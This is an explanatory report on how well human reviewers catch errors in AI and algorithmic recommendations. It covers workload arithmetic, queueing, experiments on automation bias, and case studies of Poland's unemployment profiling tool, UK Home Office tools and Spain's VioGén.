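As patent examiners' time per file shrank, the same examiners searched less for earlier inventions, made fewer of the rejections that take longest to argue, and granted more patents. The later version of the study, Frakes and Wasserman (2017), found that the additional patents were of below-average quality. IPWatchdog's *Professors Brief Capitol Hill Staffers on Proposal to Weed Out 'Bad Patents'* (2019) reports that examiners at the highest grade had a 29% higher grant rate than those at the lowest. It also reports the researchers' estimate that doubling examination time would cut the overall grant rate by 19 percentage points.

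Some of these promotions also reduced supervision, which could itself raise the grant rate. The researchers tried to separate the two effects by comparing promotions and pay rises that changed examiners' hours with those that did not. A patent examiner must grant an application unless they can give a reason to refuse it, so lack of time favours granting. The result matters for AI review because lack of time also favours accepting a recommendation that an officer can approve with one click.

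### Choosing which cases to check

Triage means selecting cases for review by how likely they are to be wrong. If triage puts half of all errors (2,400) among the 22,500 cases the agency checks, the same five reviewers catch 1,680 errors instead of 630. A brief check of every case would then have to catch 35% of all errors to do as well.

It is hard to know which cases contain errors. Sending reviewers only the cases in which the system reports low confidence can miss errors made with high confidence. Two wage payments in one month look like clear evidence of undeclared earnings, so a case in which the employer merely ran payroll early might never reach a reviewer.

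Systems that are almost equally accurate can need very different amounts of review, so a buyer can't judge the workload from accuracy alone. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a study of AI systems that carry out tasks in many steps, cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach a reliability target of 76%, one needed human review of 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. The second probably needed less review because its warning signs identified its errors more accurately. For the invented agency, a gap of that size would mean 11,520 more checks a year, enough to occupy two and a half reviewers.

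### Wrong reversals

Reviewers also reject correct recommendations. If they overturn 5% of the correct ones they check, thorough review of the random sample would correct 630 errors but introduce 1,080 new ones. Review would therefore increase the agency's wrong outcomes from 4,800 to 5,250.

| Method | Cases checked | Errors caught | Correct outputs wrongly overturned | Wrong outcomes after review |
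|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4,800 |
| Thorough check of a random sample | 22,500 | 630 | 1,080 | 5,250 |
| Thorough check after triage | 22,500 | 1,680 | 1,005 | 4,125 |
| Brief check of everything, 13% detection | 120,000 | about 630 | 5,760 | about 9,930 |

The last row assumes that hurried reviewers also overturn 5% of correct outputs. They might overturn far fewer, because a reviewer who accepts nearly everything rarely makes this mistake. But to do no more damage than the thorough sample, they would have to overturn fewer than 1% of correct outputs while still finding 13% of the errors.

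In the random sample, reviewers override 7.6% of the recommendations they check. Nearly two-thirds of these overrides are mistakes, but a manager who saw only the override rate might take it as a sign of vigilance. Reviewing the sample reduces wrong outcomes only if reviewers wrongly overturn less than about 2.9% of correct outputs.

That limit gets stricter as the system improves. If only 1% of recommendations were wrong, the same reviewers would correct about 158 errors and introduce about 1,114. To correct more errors than they introduced, they would need a rate of wrong reversals below about 0.7%.

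### Why a nearly full office falls behind

The capacity constraint compares totals for a whole year, but cases arrive unevenly. An office that has just enough time on average can still keep people waiting, because reviewers cannot save an idle hour on Monday for a surge on Thursday.

The simplest queue formula is W = 1/(μ − λ). Here μ is the number of cases the office can review per day, λ is the average number that arrive, and W is the average time in days from a case's arrival to the end of its review. With a capacity of 100 cases a day:

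- 90 arrivals a day give an average of 0.1 day;
- 99 arrivals a day give an average of one day;
- 100 or more give no stable average, because the backlog keeps growing.

A 10% increase in arrivals, from 90 to 99 a day, makes the average time ten times as long, raising it to one day. The office also loses most of its ability to recover from a surge. After 50 extra cases arrive, an office with room for ten more a day needs about five days to catch up, while one with room for only one more needs about 50.

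The formula treats the reviewers as one fast reviewer and assumes that cases arrive independently at random and that review times follow a particular probability distribution. Bartolucci and Vivo use a more general version, in which waits also get longer as review times vary more. A few claims that take all afternoon can delay everyone else, even if the average review is short.

Whether a queue forms depends on whether the invented agency controls how many cases arrive for review. If it reviews a random sample, reviewers can take a new case whenever they finish one, and no case has to wait. If a rule requires review of every stopped payment, or triage flags cases as they come in, the agency cannot choose how many arrive. Filling all 22,500 places with such cases would leave no spare capacity.

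*Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) applies the same reasoning to a system that passes a case to a person when it cannot settle on a single answer. The rate at which cases arrive, multiplied by the share passed on, must stay below the rate at which experts can review them. When the experts are short of time, the proposed system allows a higher rate of misclassification so that it passes on fewer cases. This keeps the queue under control, but the staff shortage then harms the people whose cases the system gets wrong.

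Errors that reviewers miss can also create more work for them. Suppose a third of the 4,170 errors left after review of the random sample lead to complaints, and each complaint takes an hour to resolve. If the same five reviewers handle the complaints, they lose 1,390 hours and can properly check only 18,330 cases instead of 22,500. They would then catch about 513 errors, leaving more errors that could lead to complaints.

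Bartolucci and Vivo conclude that AI relieves an overloaded office only if it handles a large enough share of the work, and if review plus expected rework takes less human time than doing the task manually. They also find that as a queue grows, a reviewer who wants to keep work moving will rationally check fewer outputs and spend less time on each. Their result comes from a model, not from observing offices, but it suggests that scrutiny falls when the office is busiest.

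### Capping the work that comes in

Hiring may never catch up with review work if outsiders decide how much of it arrives. Patent offices, courts and academic journals accept submissions from anyone, and generative AI makes submissions much easier to write. Naito (2026) notes in *Flow-by-Flow* that the Japan Patent Office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times the previous month's number, and that trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting. If review work grows by 30% a year and capacity is otherwise fixed, doubling the staff once delays the overload by only 2.6 years.

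Naito proposes capping the time reviewers spend. A patent office, for example, might allow its examiners a combined 100 hours of review a week and carry unfinished files over to the next week. The office would also score each submission by features a machine can count, such as the number of claims and pages. Submitters who exceeded the score threshold or a personal allowance would have to spend their own time to proceed, for example by waiting at an office that verifies their identity. Naito includes waiting only to show that such a mechanism is possible, and does not recommend it as it stands because it would most burden disabled people and those in remote places.

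The cap prevents an office from responding to a surge by reading every file faster. It does not shorten the queue, which still grows without limit if the office accepts more work than the cap allows. In Naito's simulations, the full design delayed overload by a median of three years compared with strengthening supervision alone. The advantage disappeared in most runs if applicants learned to get around the score within about six years.

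Naito describes the constraint as an "uncalibrated hypothesis about institutional capacity". The multiplication is sound, since reviewers cannot spend more time than they have. But nobody has measured the values needed to make it a usable limit, including how long an adequate review takes and the workload at which errors start to rise. Naito suggests that institutions estimate these values from their own records by comparing each reviewer's workload with the defects they missed and the decisions that others later reversed.

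The proposal is not designed for a benefits agency, whose workload depends on its caseload, and making claimants wait to protect reviewers would be hard to defend. But the agency can limit its own system's output. In the example, it could cap the system at 22,500 recommendations a year and check each one properly. This is practical for optional work such as fraud reviews, where the agency can open fewer cases, but much less practical for new claims, because somebody still has to decide the other 97,500.

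*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends a similar limit for organisations that use AI agents. The organisation sets a maximum load that each reviewer can sustain. If the load exceeds this limit, the system must slow down, pause its low-priority agents or wait for more reviewers, so the number of staff controls the system's speed.

### Fatigue, unequal harms and learning

The worked example assumes that reviewers are equally accurate throughout the day. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) simulates reviewers who improve as they warm up and then get worse as their workload accumulates. The study based this pattern on psychology and did not measure it in an office. If the detection rate in the worked example were 70% for the first half of each day's cases and 50% for the second half, the team would catch 540 errors in its random sample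 instead of 630.

US federal regulations (eCFR) limit the workload of medical laboratory staff who screen cell samples for signs of disease. Each person may examine at most 100 slides in 24 hours and must spread 100 slides over at least eight hours, an average of 4.8 minutes each. The 100-slide limit is an absolute maximum, and laboratories may not use it as a performance target.

A supervisor must also set a personal limit for each screener, based partly on rechecking 10% of the cases the screener judged negative, and must reassess that limit at least every six months. An agency could set personal limits the same way even if benefit claims vary too much for a fixed maximum, because the limits depend on each reviewer's performance.

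The example also treats all errors as equally serious. A wrong recommendation might cost one claimant a few pounds and leave another unable to pay the rent. Suppose 480 of the 4,800 errors are as serious as the second. Random sampling would catch about 63 of them. If the agency instead checked the cases with the most at stake, and those included 80% of the serious errors, it would catch about 269. Wrong reversals also vary in seriousness. Overturning a correct recommendation to continue a payment cuts off someone entitled to it, while overturning a correct recommendation to stop one creates an overpayment.

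Finally, the arithmetic counts each caught error as a single correction, although reviewers and institutions can also learn from it. If early payroll dates caused a quarter of the 4,800 errors, fixing how the model handles them would prevent up to 1,200 errors the following year, nearly twice as many as the random sample catches.

Reviewers can lose skill too, especially if they rarely decide cases themselves. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends keeping some decisions for people so that they maintain their oversight skills. Making those decisions leaves less time for checking. The invented team can make about 90 proper checks per working day. If each of its five reviewers also decided two claims a day unaided, at 20 minutes each, the team would have time for only about 80 checks.

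## Do reviewers catch errors when they have the time and the training?

The 70% detection rate in the worked example, for errors that reviewers checked properly, was an assumption. Researchers estimate real detection rates by giving people AI advice, some of it deliberately wrong, and counting how often they accept the wrong advice. Participants usually have enough time to check, and some are professionals, but in several experiments they still missed more than half of the errors.

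### What more time achieves

A 2025 trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan came fairly close to ideal conditions for review. The doctors had all completed a 20-hour course on large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT. The course covered how to evaluate their output critically. The doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's suggestions. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

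In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, half the doctors received suggestions with errors planted in three of the six. They scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the other doctors. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. If the whole loss came from the three flawed cases, it averaged about 28 points per case.

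The trial's comparison group received error-free advice and no doctors worked without AI, so the gap combines the harm from wrong suggestions with the loss of useful ones. Ben-Michael, Greiner and Huang (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, propose comparing a person alone, an AI alone and the two together. Another experiment, with 223 health professionals, measured a baseline and found that their accuracy fell below it when they received wrong advice, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education.

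In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment on AI-assisted pathology, participants relied more on the AI when they had to hurry. When its advice was wrong, their performance fell by more than the time pressure alone would explain. Hurrying also hurt people who worked without the AI, and the AI's help made that decline less noticeable overall. A hurried reviewer may therefore do better on average with the AI than without it, but be worse at catching its mistakes than a reviewer with more time.

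More time does little for a reviewer who doesn't know what to look for. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 online workers in the United States to check greenhouse gas figures against tables from company reports. The workers believed that an AI had extracted the figures, but the researchers had prepared them by hand. Detection depended heavily on the type of error:

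- The workers caught 82% of errors such as two confused digits.
- They caught about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or emissions category.
- They caught only 31% of errors that required them to understand the rules for what counts as a valid figure, even though those rules appeared at the bottom of every screen.

The workers spent an average of 55 seconds on a figure, whether or not they judged it correctly. After the researchers controlled for other differences, slower workers were more accurate, but they also rejected more figures that were correct.

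The early-payroll case resembles the errors that the workers seldom caught, because an officer can see the mistake only by applying the benefit rules.

### Professionals and online participants

Many of the best-known findings on automation bias come from studies of people with no experience of the task. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, to answer questions such as whether a criminal would reoffend. When experts did tasks that matched their real work, the evidence for automation bias was much weaker or absent. The survey suggests that many participants had no reason to check carefully.

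Beck and colleagues tested whether a bonus would improve accuracy by offering half of their workers £0.75 if they finished among the most accurate 10%. Accuracy did not improve. The sum was small and most workers could not win it, so the result is weak evidence about how a salary and professional pride might affect accuracy.

Professionals had a modest advantage over online participants in a direct comparison. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) gave the same educational tutoring decisions to tutors and to paid research participants recruited through the website Prolific. When the AI gave a wrong answer without an explanation, the tutors were also wrong 66% of the time and the online participants 75.5% of the time. When the AI supplied written reasoning as its only explanation, the groups no longer differed significantly. That does not prove that they performed equally, but it gives an agency little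 reason to assume that its professionals will notice when a fluent argument is wrong.

### Reviewers' own preferences

Reviewers may also accept advice more readily when it fits what they already believe. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc call this selective adherence and tested it in experiments in the Netherlands, published in 2023. Participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence. Some were told that an algorithm had made the prediction, and others that a human expert had.

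Participants followed the algorithm no more than the expert, so the researchers found no automation bias. However, participants who accepted wrong advice from both sources equally often would have produced the same result. In the second experiment, participants were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. Whether the advice came from an algorithm again made no significant difference.

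A third experiment tested civil servants and found neither automation bias nor selective adherence. It took place shortly after a scandal in which the Dutch authorities had wrongly accused families of childcare benefit fraud. The researchers suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. If so, officials might become less alert as their memory of it fades.

The European Commission's in-house science service, the Joint Research Centre, found a less encouraging result among private-sector professionals. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 people in 2023 who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants for a job or a loan and chose one applicant from each pair. The applicants were real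 people who had earlier done a set of sums or decided how much of a loan to repay, and the professionals earned more if the applicant they chose had performed well.

One group decided without AI. A second received recommendations from a "generic" AI that used gender and nationality, and a third received them from a "fair" AI that used neither. The researchers told participants which system they had and warned those with the generic one that relying on it could lead them to discriminate. The screen also showed how each characteristic affected an applicant's grade.

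Participants followed the two systems equally. Without AI, they tended to favour women over men. This preference disappeared with the fair AI, and with the generic AI they favoured men instead. The fair AI did not reduce bias over nationality. Participants' own preferences still influenced their choices with both systems.

These professionals often overrode the AI. Even when it gave one applicant a much better grade, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Yet their choices as a whole still moved towards the applicants the discriminatory system favoured.

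Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed 13 of the participants afterwards and found that they saw themselves as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. The interviewees also wanted feedback on whether earlier decisions had turned out well and clearer instructions on when to override the AI.

### Why expertise helps unevenly

A radiologist knows what a tumour looks like but may not know which scans a new product tends to misread.

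Subject knowledge helps reviewers catch errors. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, or breast X-rays. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to make the product seem credible, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

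| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups were almost equally accurate when the suggestions were right, so experience made a large difference only when the suggestions were wrong. A hospital with a reliable system could therefore replace senior reviewers with junior ones and see little change in everyday results, while losing much of its ability to catch errors.

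More recent evidence also suggests that more senior reviewers are less prone to automation bias. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* simulated breast-cancer assessments with about 20 trainee radiologists and found that the odds of automation bias were about 91% lower at the higher level of training. The sample is too small to estimate the size of the effect reliably, and the trainees read written descriptions instead of images.

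Knowledge about the system itself is harder to teach. The course in Pakistan covered the weaknesses of language models in general, but a doctor who knows that ChatGPT sometimes makes mistakes still has to work out which suggestions are wrong. Developers often try to solve this by showing an explanation or a confidence score with each output.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), the largest review of such experiments, found no clear benefit from either time or training. It combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, expressing each result as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by how much individual scores vary. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

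People working with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23). On average, neither explanations nor confidence scores significantly changed these results. A newer experiment, *Engaging with AI* (2025), found that showing the AI's confidence helped people follow it more when it was right and less when it was wrong, although they still tended to follow some wrong advice.

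The results may be weak partly because participants rarely found out whether they had been right. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-examined the 74 papers in the meta-analysis. A typical study had one session, 30 cases and no practice, and only ten of the 74 papers included a condition in which participants learned the correct answers.

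The benefit of explanations seemed to depend on that feedback. Where participants had explanations but no feedback, they and the AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.31). Where they had both, the estimate was positive (*g* = 0.3), although the data are also compatible with no benefit. A plausible reason is that an officer who learns that "income inconsistent with declaration" was a false alarm in several December cases can start to distrust that explanation in December, while an officer who gets no feedback would still find it convincing.

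This evidence is only suggestive, since just 24 results combined explanations with feedback. None of the experiments randomly assigned participants to receive feedback or not, so the studies with feedback may have differed from the rest in other ways. Practice may also teach people little. *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, published in The Parliament Magazine, describes an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked.

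### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

An agency can also hide the AI's recommendation until the reviewer has recorded a decision. There is less evidence on this, and it is older. In a 2022 experiment with 19 veterinary radiologists, Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues found that those who gave a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether its advice was right or wrong, and were no better at telling good advice from bad.

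Asking reviewers to reflect may work better than changing the order. *First Impressions* (2026), a study of AI summaries in online shopping, cites an experiment on predicting diabetes in which explanations combined with guided reflection reduced over-reliance and improved accuracy.

An officer who decides first also does all the work of an unaided decision, so the system saves no time. An agency might accept this for a small sample of cases, but doing it for all of them would defeat the purpose of buying the system.

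Small differences in effort also affect how many errors reviewers catch. Beck and colleagues required half of their workers to type in the right figure whenever they rejected one. These workers made fewer corrections and accepted more wrong figures than workers who could reject a figure with one click. They also rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% against 66%, but that difference disappeared in the fuller statistical analysis. An agency that demands a written report for each override should likewise expect fewer wrong reversals and more missed errors.

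### When the AI is more accurate than the reviewer

Whether that exchange is worthwhile depends on how good the system is. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment on how people use AI advice, distinguishes corrective overrides, in which a person rejects wrong advice, from detrimental overrides, in which the rejected advice was correct. As in the worked example, review improves accuracy only if corrective overrides outnumber detrimental ones.

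Vaccaro and colleagues found that how well people and AI performed together depended strongly on which was more accurate alone. When people were more accurate, the combination did better than either (*g* = 0.46). When the AI was more accurate, adding a person made the result worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). The person made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems studied.

Vaccaro and colleagues describe a set of experiments in which human review improved the results of one AI system and worsened those of another that was equally accurate. The AI classified 73% of bird photographs correctly, people alone managed 81%, and together they reached 90%. People's overrides therefore corrected 170 more errors than they introduced per 1,000 photographs. In detecting fake hotel reviews, the AI also scored 73%, but people alone scored only 55% and the combination 69%, so overrides introduced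 40 more errors than they corrected per 1,000 reviews. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are worse at a task are also worse at judging when to trust the machine.

The same problem appeared early in medicine. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial with 50 doctors in which access to a language model did not significantly improve their diagnostic scores. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than doctors who used conventional resources. AI systems have improved considerably since these experiments, so institutions probably now face this problem in more kinds of work.

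Making reviewers more suspicious can backfire. Suppose reviewers catch 40% of a system's errors and reverse 2% of its correct answers. After a warning about automation bias, they catch 50% of the errors but also reverse 4% of the correct answers. The table gives the share of correct outcomes after review.

| Accuracy of the AI alone | After ordinary review | After review by the warned reviewers |
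|---|---|---|
| 70% | 80.6% | 82.2% |
| 90% | 92.2% | 91.4% |

Reviewers respond to the warning in the same way with both systems, but it helps with the weaker one and does harm with the stronger one. The error rate also matters in interpreting Beck and colleagues' finding that workers with negative attitudes towards AI were more accurate, because four of the seven figures on which each worker was scored were wrong. Suspicion improves accuracy when more than half of the outputs are wrong, but the same attitude might lower it in an agency whose system is wrong 4% of the time.

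But reviewers can have reasons other than accuracy to override an AI. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, most participants would have earned significantly more by always following the AI, whether it was the fair model or the generic one. The generic hiring model was also more accurate than the fair one in the developers' tests, at about 91% against 85%. A professional who rejected the generic model's advice to treat women equally might have chosen an applicant who scored lower on the sums. That override would be a mistake by the experiment's measure of performance, but under discrimination law it could be what the reviewer was there to do.

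### What money and training could repair

A well-funded institution could fix several of these problems. It could employ people who know the subject and give them enough time that they do not rely on the AI out of haste. The evidence is strongest for subject knowledge, since the very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones. The institution could also make rejecting an output as easy as accepting it, and tell reviewers clearly when to override the AI.

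It could also pay for feedback, at least where someone can establish the correct decision. Specialists could decide a selection of past benefit claims from the full files and show officers which recommendations had been wrong. In other work, the correct decision may never be known. An employer can see how the people it hired perform, but not how the rejected applicants would have done, and a bank does not learn whether someone it turned down would have repaid. A larger training budget does not supply these missing outcomes, and Berger and colleagues warn that people learn poorly from late or unreliable feedback.

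Even experienced, well-paid reviewers would have limits. The best group of radiologists gave the wrong rating in more than half of the cases where the AI's suggestion was wrong. Better-trained reviewers may also share a biased system's preferences. Or they may put their employer's interests ahead of an applicant's, which the employer has little reason to spend money on changing.

More staff would not help either if the system is more accurate than they are and they cannot tell which of them is wrong when they disagree with it. An institution in this position might do better to divide the work. For example, the system could match wage records while an officer speaks to the claimant about anything that looks odd. Vaccaro and colleagues found only three experiments that assigned people and AI separate parts of a task in advance. The average effect in those experiments was positive (*g* = 0.22),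 but with so few of them it could easily be due to chance.

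## What happened in public agencies where the human check was weak?

Researchers can measure a detection rate because they know which answers are wrong. A public agency usually does not know this, and the override rate is the easiest figure for it to produce. There is enough evidence to examine how people checked seven public systems in six countries. The check was weak in most of them, but workers at a child-welfare hotline in Pennsylvania often resisted wrong scores.

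Several of the systems are much simpler than current AI. Poland's added up points, and Australia's spread a yearly income evenly over 26 fortnights. But their reviewers, like the benefits officer with the early payroll, had to notice that an official-looking result was wrong and then act on it.

### What an override rate can show

A low override rate alone proves little about how well people review. If 5% of outputs are wrong, a perfect reviewer overrides 5% of them, but so does a reviewer who rejects every twentieth file without reading it.

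The rate combines errors that reviewers correct with correct outputs that they wrongly reverse:

*override rate = e × c + (1 − e) × w*

Here *e* is the share of outputs that are wrong, *c* is the share of wrong outputs that reviewers reject, and *w* is the share of correct outputs that they reject. Many combinations of *c* and *w* give the same total. The table shows three reviewers who each handle 10,000 outputs, of which 500 are wrong. It assumes that rejecting a correct output produces a wrong outcome.

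| Reviewer | Wrong outputs rejected | Correct outputs rejected | Override rate | Wrong outcomes after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 500 | 0 | 5% | 0 |
| Right in half of all rejections | 250 | 250 | 5% | 500 |
| Rejects every twentieth file unread | 25 | 475 | 5% | 950 |

The second reviewer leaves as many wrong outcomes as there would be with no review at all, and the third nearly doubles them.

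Reviewers cannot correct more errors than the number of outputs they override, so *c*, the share of errors they correct, is at most the override rate divided by the error rate. If reviewers override 1% of outputs and an independent check finds that 20% are wrong, they are correcting at most one error in twenty. A low override rate is therefore strong evidence that review is nominal if a separate check has found many errors, but weak evidence if nobody has checked for errors.

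### Too little time, and more work to disagree

Poland has the best-documented override rate. In 2014 its job centres began using a scoring tool to sort unemployed people into three "profiles of assistance". The software took the answers to eight questions from existing records, and a counsellor entered answers to another 16 during an interview. Each answer earned up to eight points, which the software combined into two scores, for "distance from the labour market" and "readiness to enter or return" to it. The software then recommended a profile.

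The profile determined what help people could get. People in profile II could apply for the widest range, including training and subsidised jobs. About a third of unemployed people were put in profile III, which excluded them from all the regular programmes, and the special programmes meant for them rarely existed. They had no right to appeal against the classification, according to Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*.

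Counsellors had the final say, but they changed the recommended profile in only 0.58% of cases. They could accept a profile without giving a reason, but to change one they had to type a justification, and they saw an on-screen warning that the system recorded every change. The ministry could then inspect these changes. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* attributes the low number of changes mostly to lack of time, and also to fear of repercussions from supervisors if someone later questioned the decision.

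Counsellors were severely short of time. When the reform began, there were on average 234 unemployed people per counsellor. The average interview in December 2014 took 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds for each question the counsellor had to ask. In 2015, 69% of interviews took four minutes or less. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska infer that counsellors probably did not ask some of the questions directly. One unemployed man was surprised when his counsellor started the questions without telling him that this was the profiling interview, and he never learned which profile he received.

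Nearly half of counsellors (49.3%) had changed a profile at least once, so many knew how to do it. This is compatible with an override rate of 0.58%, which would mean about 1.4 changes per counsellor if each had profiled 234 people. But overrides were so rare that they could have corrected only a small share of errors unless the tool was extremely accurate. If 5% of profiles were wrong, for example, counsellors corrected fewer than one wrong profile in eight.

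*Politics and algorithmic articulation of law* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur, 2025) later gave a higher upper limit, putting corrections at below 4%. Both figures exclude cases in which counsellors influenced the result without overriding it, by choosing answers that would produce the profile they wanted.

Homelessness, for example, was not among the 22 possible answers to the question about obstacles to finding a job. Some counsellors entered "too much competition" or "health restrictions" instead. Others made sure that a homeless person ended up in profile III whatever the software calculated. Both groups exercised real judgement, but the override log would not necessarily show it, and profile III left the homeless person with almost no help.

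The larger problem was that nobody could say what a wrong profile was. The law called for help appropriate to each person's needs, but the ministry had adjusted the formula to put about 60% of people in profile II and 20% in each of the other two. It later changed the targets to 70% and 15% respectively, which it estimated would affect the classification of more than a tenth of unemployed people. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur found that the ministry had done no statistical analysis of what people needed or how likely they were to find work. A counsellor could judge that someone needed training, but could not show that the software had miscalculated, because the boundaries between profiles depended on how the ministry wanted to divide the money.

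Counsellors also differed from office to office, so a single national override rate averages over different practices. *Profiling von Arbeitslosen* (2018), an article from the German internet research institute HIIG, reports that for many counsellors the computer effectively made the decision, while others treated its result as one part of a broader assessment or adjusted it to what the unemployed person expected.

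In an official evaluation, 44% of job centres called the tool useless in their daily work and 80% wanted it changed. Poland's Supreme Audit Office found it ineffective and potentially discriminatory. The government withdrew it in 2019, after the Constitutional Tribunal ruled that an act of parliament, not a ministerial regulation, should have specified the personal data the tool used. The ruling was not based on the quality of human review. The figures on overrides and interview times are reliable because they come from the electronic system that all job centres used, but no one counted how many people lost help they should have had.

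Britain's Home Office, the interior ministry, uses a tool with a similar imbalance. Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) applies "business rules" to immigration records and recommends which action staff should consider next. Staff have to give an explanation when they reject a recommendation but not when they accept one, according to *Automating the hostile environment*, an analysis by Privacy International, a British campaign group that obtained internal documents after a year of information requests. Staff can also change a rejection for longer than they can change an acceptance.

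Having to explain each rejection, even briefly, can deter staff with many cases from rejecting recommendations. If a caseworker handled 60 recommendations a day and each explanation took two minutes, rejecting half of them would take an extra hour. As in the experiment on greenhouse gas figures, the effort can discourage justified rejections as well as careless ones. But written reasons also give managers a record of faults in the system. An agency could keep that record and remove the imbalance by requiring a brief reason for accepting a recommendation too, although staff under pressure might then paste in the same sentence each time.

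The Home Office disputes that its staff are under pressure to accept IPIC's recommendations. It says that IPIC only recommends actions, and that the department encourages staff to reject unsuitable recommendations and sets no targets for acceptances or rejections. Accepting a recommendation does not carry out the action, because staff must still enter it in a separate casework system. The Home Office also says that IPIC is not "trained" and does no profiling. The department checks the data and rules once a year using a random sample.

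In ICO's *Freedom of Information Act 2000 (FOIA) Decision notice* (2024), the Information Commissioner accepted this account. But the case was about whether the Home Office could withhold parts of its documents, and the Commissioner ruled that it could. He did not test how carefully staff review recommendations or decide whether the tool complies with data protection law. The annual check would not show how carefully staff review recommendations either, because it samples data and rules. A department with no target for accepting recommendations may still have targets for how many cases staff clear, which can have much the same effect.

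The two sides also disagree about what IPIC recommends. The Home Office says that IPIC only identifies cases for a caseworker to prioritise and is not used for decisions on visa applications, removal directions or immigration bail. Privacy International replies that training materials refer to bail conditions, deportations and the scheme for EU citizens settled in Britain. If the Home Office is right, a mistaken acceptance mainly means that enforcement staff look at a person's case sooner, and later decisions offer another chance to correct the mistake. If Privacy International is right, accepting a recommendation is much closer to deciding the case.

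On 18 August 2025 Privacy International complained to the data protection regulator about two Home Office tools: IPIC and a tool that recommends whether people on immigration bail should keep wearing a GPS ankle tag. Staff used the tagging tool in more than 1,700 reviews over 80 days in 2023. Privacy International's *Complaint against the UK’s automated recommendation tools in immigration operations* argues that human review is inadequate and that some decisions may be solely automated. The group asked for an enforcement notice to stop the Home Office from processing personal data with the two tools. Computer Weekly's *ICO investigates lawfulness of algorithms used in immigration enforcement* reported that the regulator was investigating.

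The complaint had no recorded outcome as of May 2026. In October, *Automated Discrimination*, a report for the Open Rights Group (Chiusi, 2026), still listed IPIC among the tools the immigration system was testing or using. The evidence about the design is fairly good because it comes from the department's own guides, but there is much weaker evidence that the design makes staff accept wrong recommendations. A published figure for how often staff reject recommendations would not settle the question without some measure of how many recommendations are wrong.

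The regulator did reprimand the Home Office in November 2026, but over a different system, a border-control platform called Helios. Under the previous platform, a dedicated team corrected mistakes in people's records in real time. Under Helios, staff could not amend a record themselves and had to report the mistake to whoever owned the original data. They had no dedicated way to report it and were told to leave out personal information, which made the record almost impossible to identify. According to ICO's *Home Office reprimanded after personal information failings at UK border* (2026), staff sent 87 correction requests in the first ten days to the old team, which could no longer act on them. A temporary reporting system arrived more than a year later. Even when a border officer noticed an error, the traveller could still be wrongly detained for extra checks on the next trip.

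### Too little information or expertise

In Spain, a missed error can leave someone without police protection. VioGén, an Interior Ministry system in use since 2007, helps police estimate the risk that a woman who reports domestic violence will be attacked again. An officer interviews her and answers mostly yes-or-no questions on topics such as threats, weapons and the man's history. A formula then assigns one of five risk levels, from negligible to extreme, and the level determines what protection the police offer.

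For most of the system's life, the rules let officers raise the level but not lower it. Officers could therefore correct the more serious kind of error, since a score that is too low exposes a woman to further violence. But an external audit published in 2022 by Eticas, a Spanish organisation that investigates algorithms, reported that officers kept the automatic score in about 95% of cases.

It is hard for an officer to improve on that score because it is calculated from the officer's own answers, and the officer cannot see how the formula weights them. If the woman is too frightened to mention a threat, or the officer misunderstands her, the same mistake affects both the score and the officer's judgement of it. Survivors told Eticas that they were distressed when they filed their complaints and did not understand how the police would use their answers. An officer trained in domestic violence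 might recognise that someone who gives a calm or vague account can be in serious danger, but an officer without that training has little reason to doubt a score that agrees with what the woman said.

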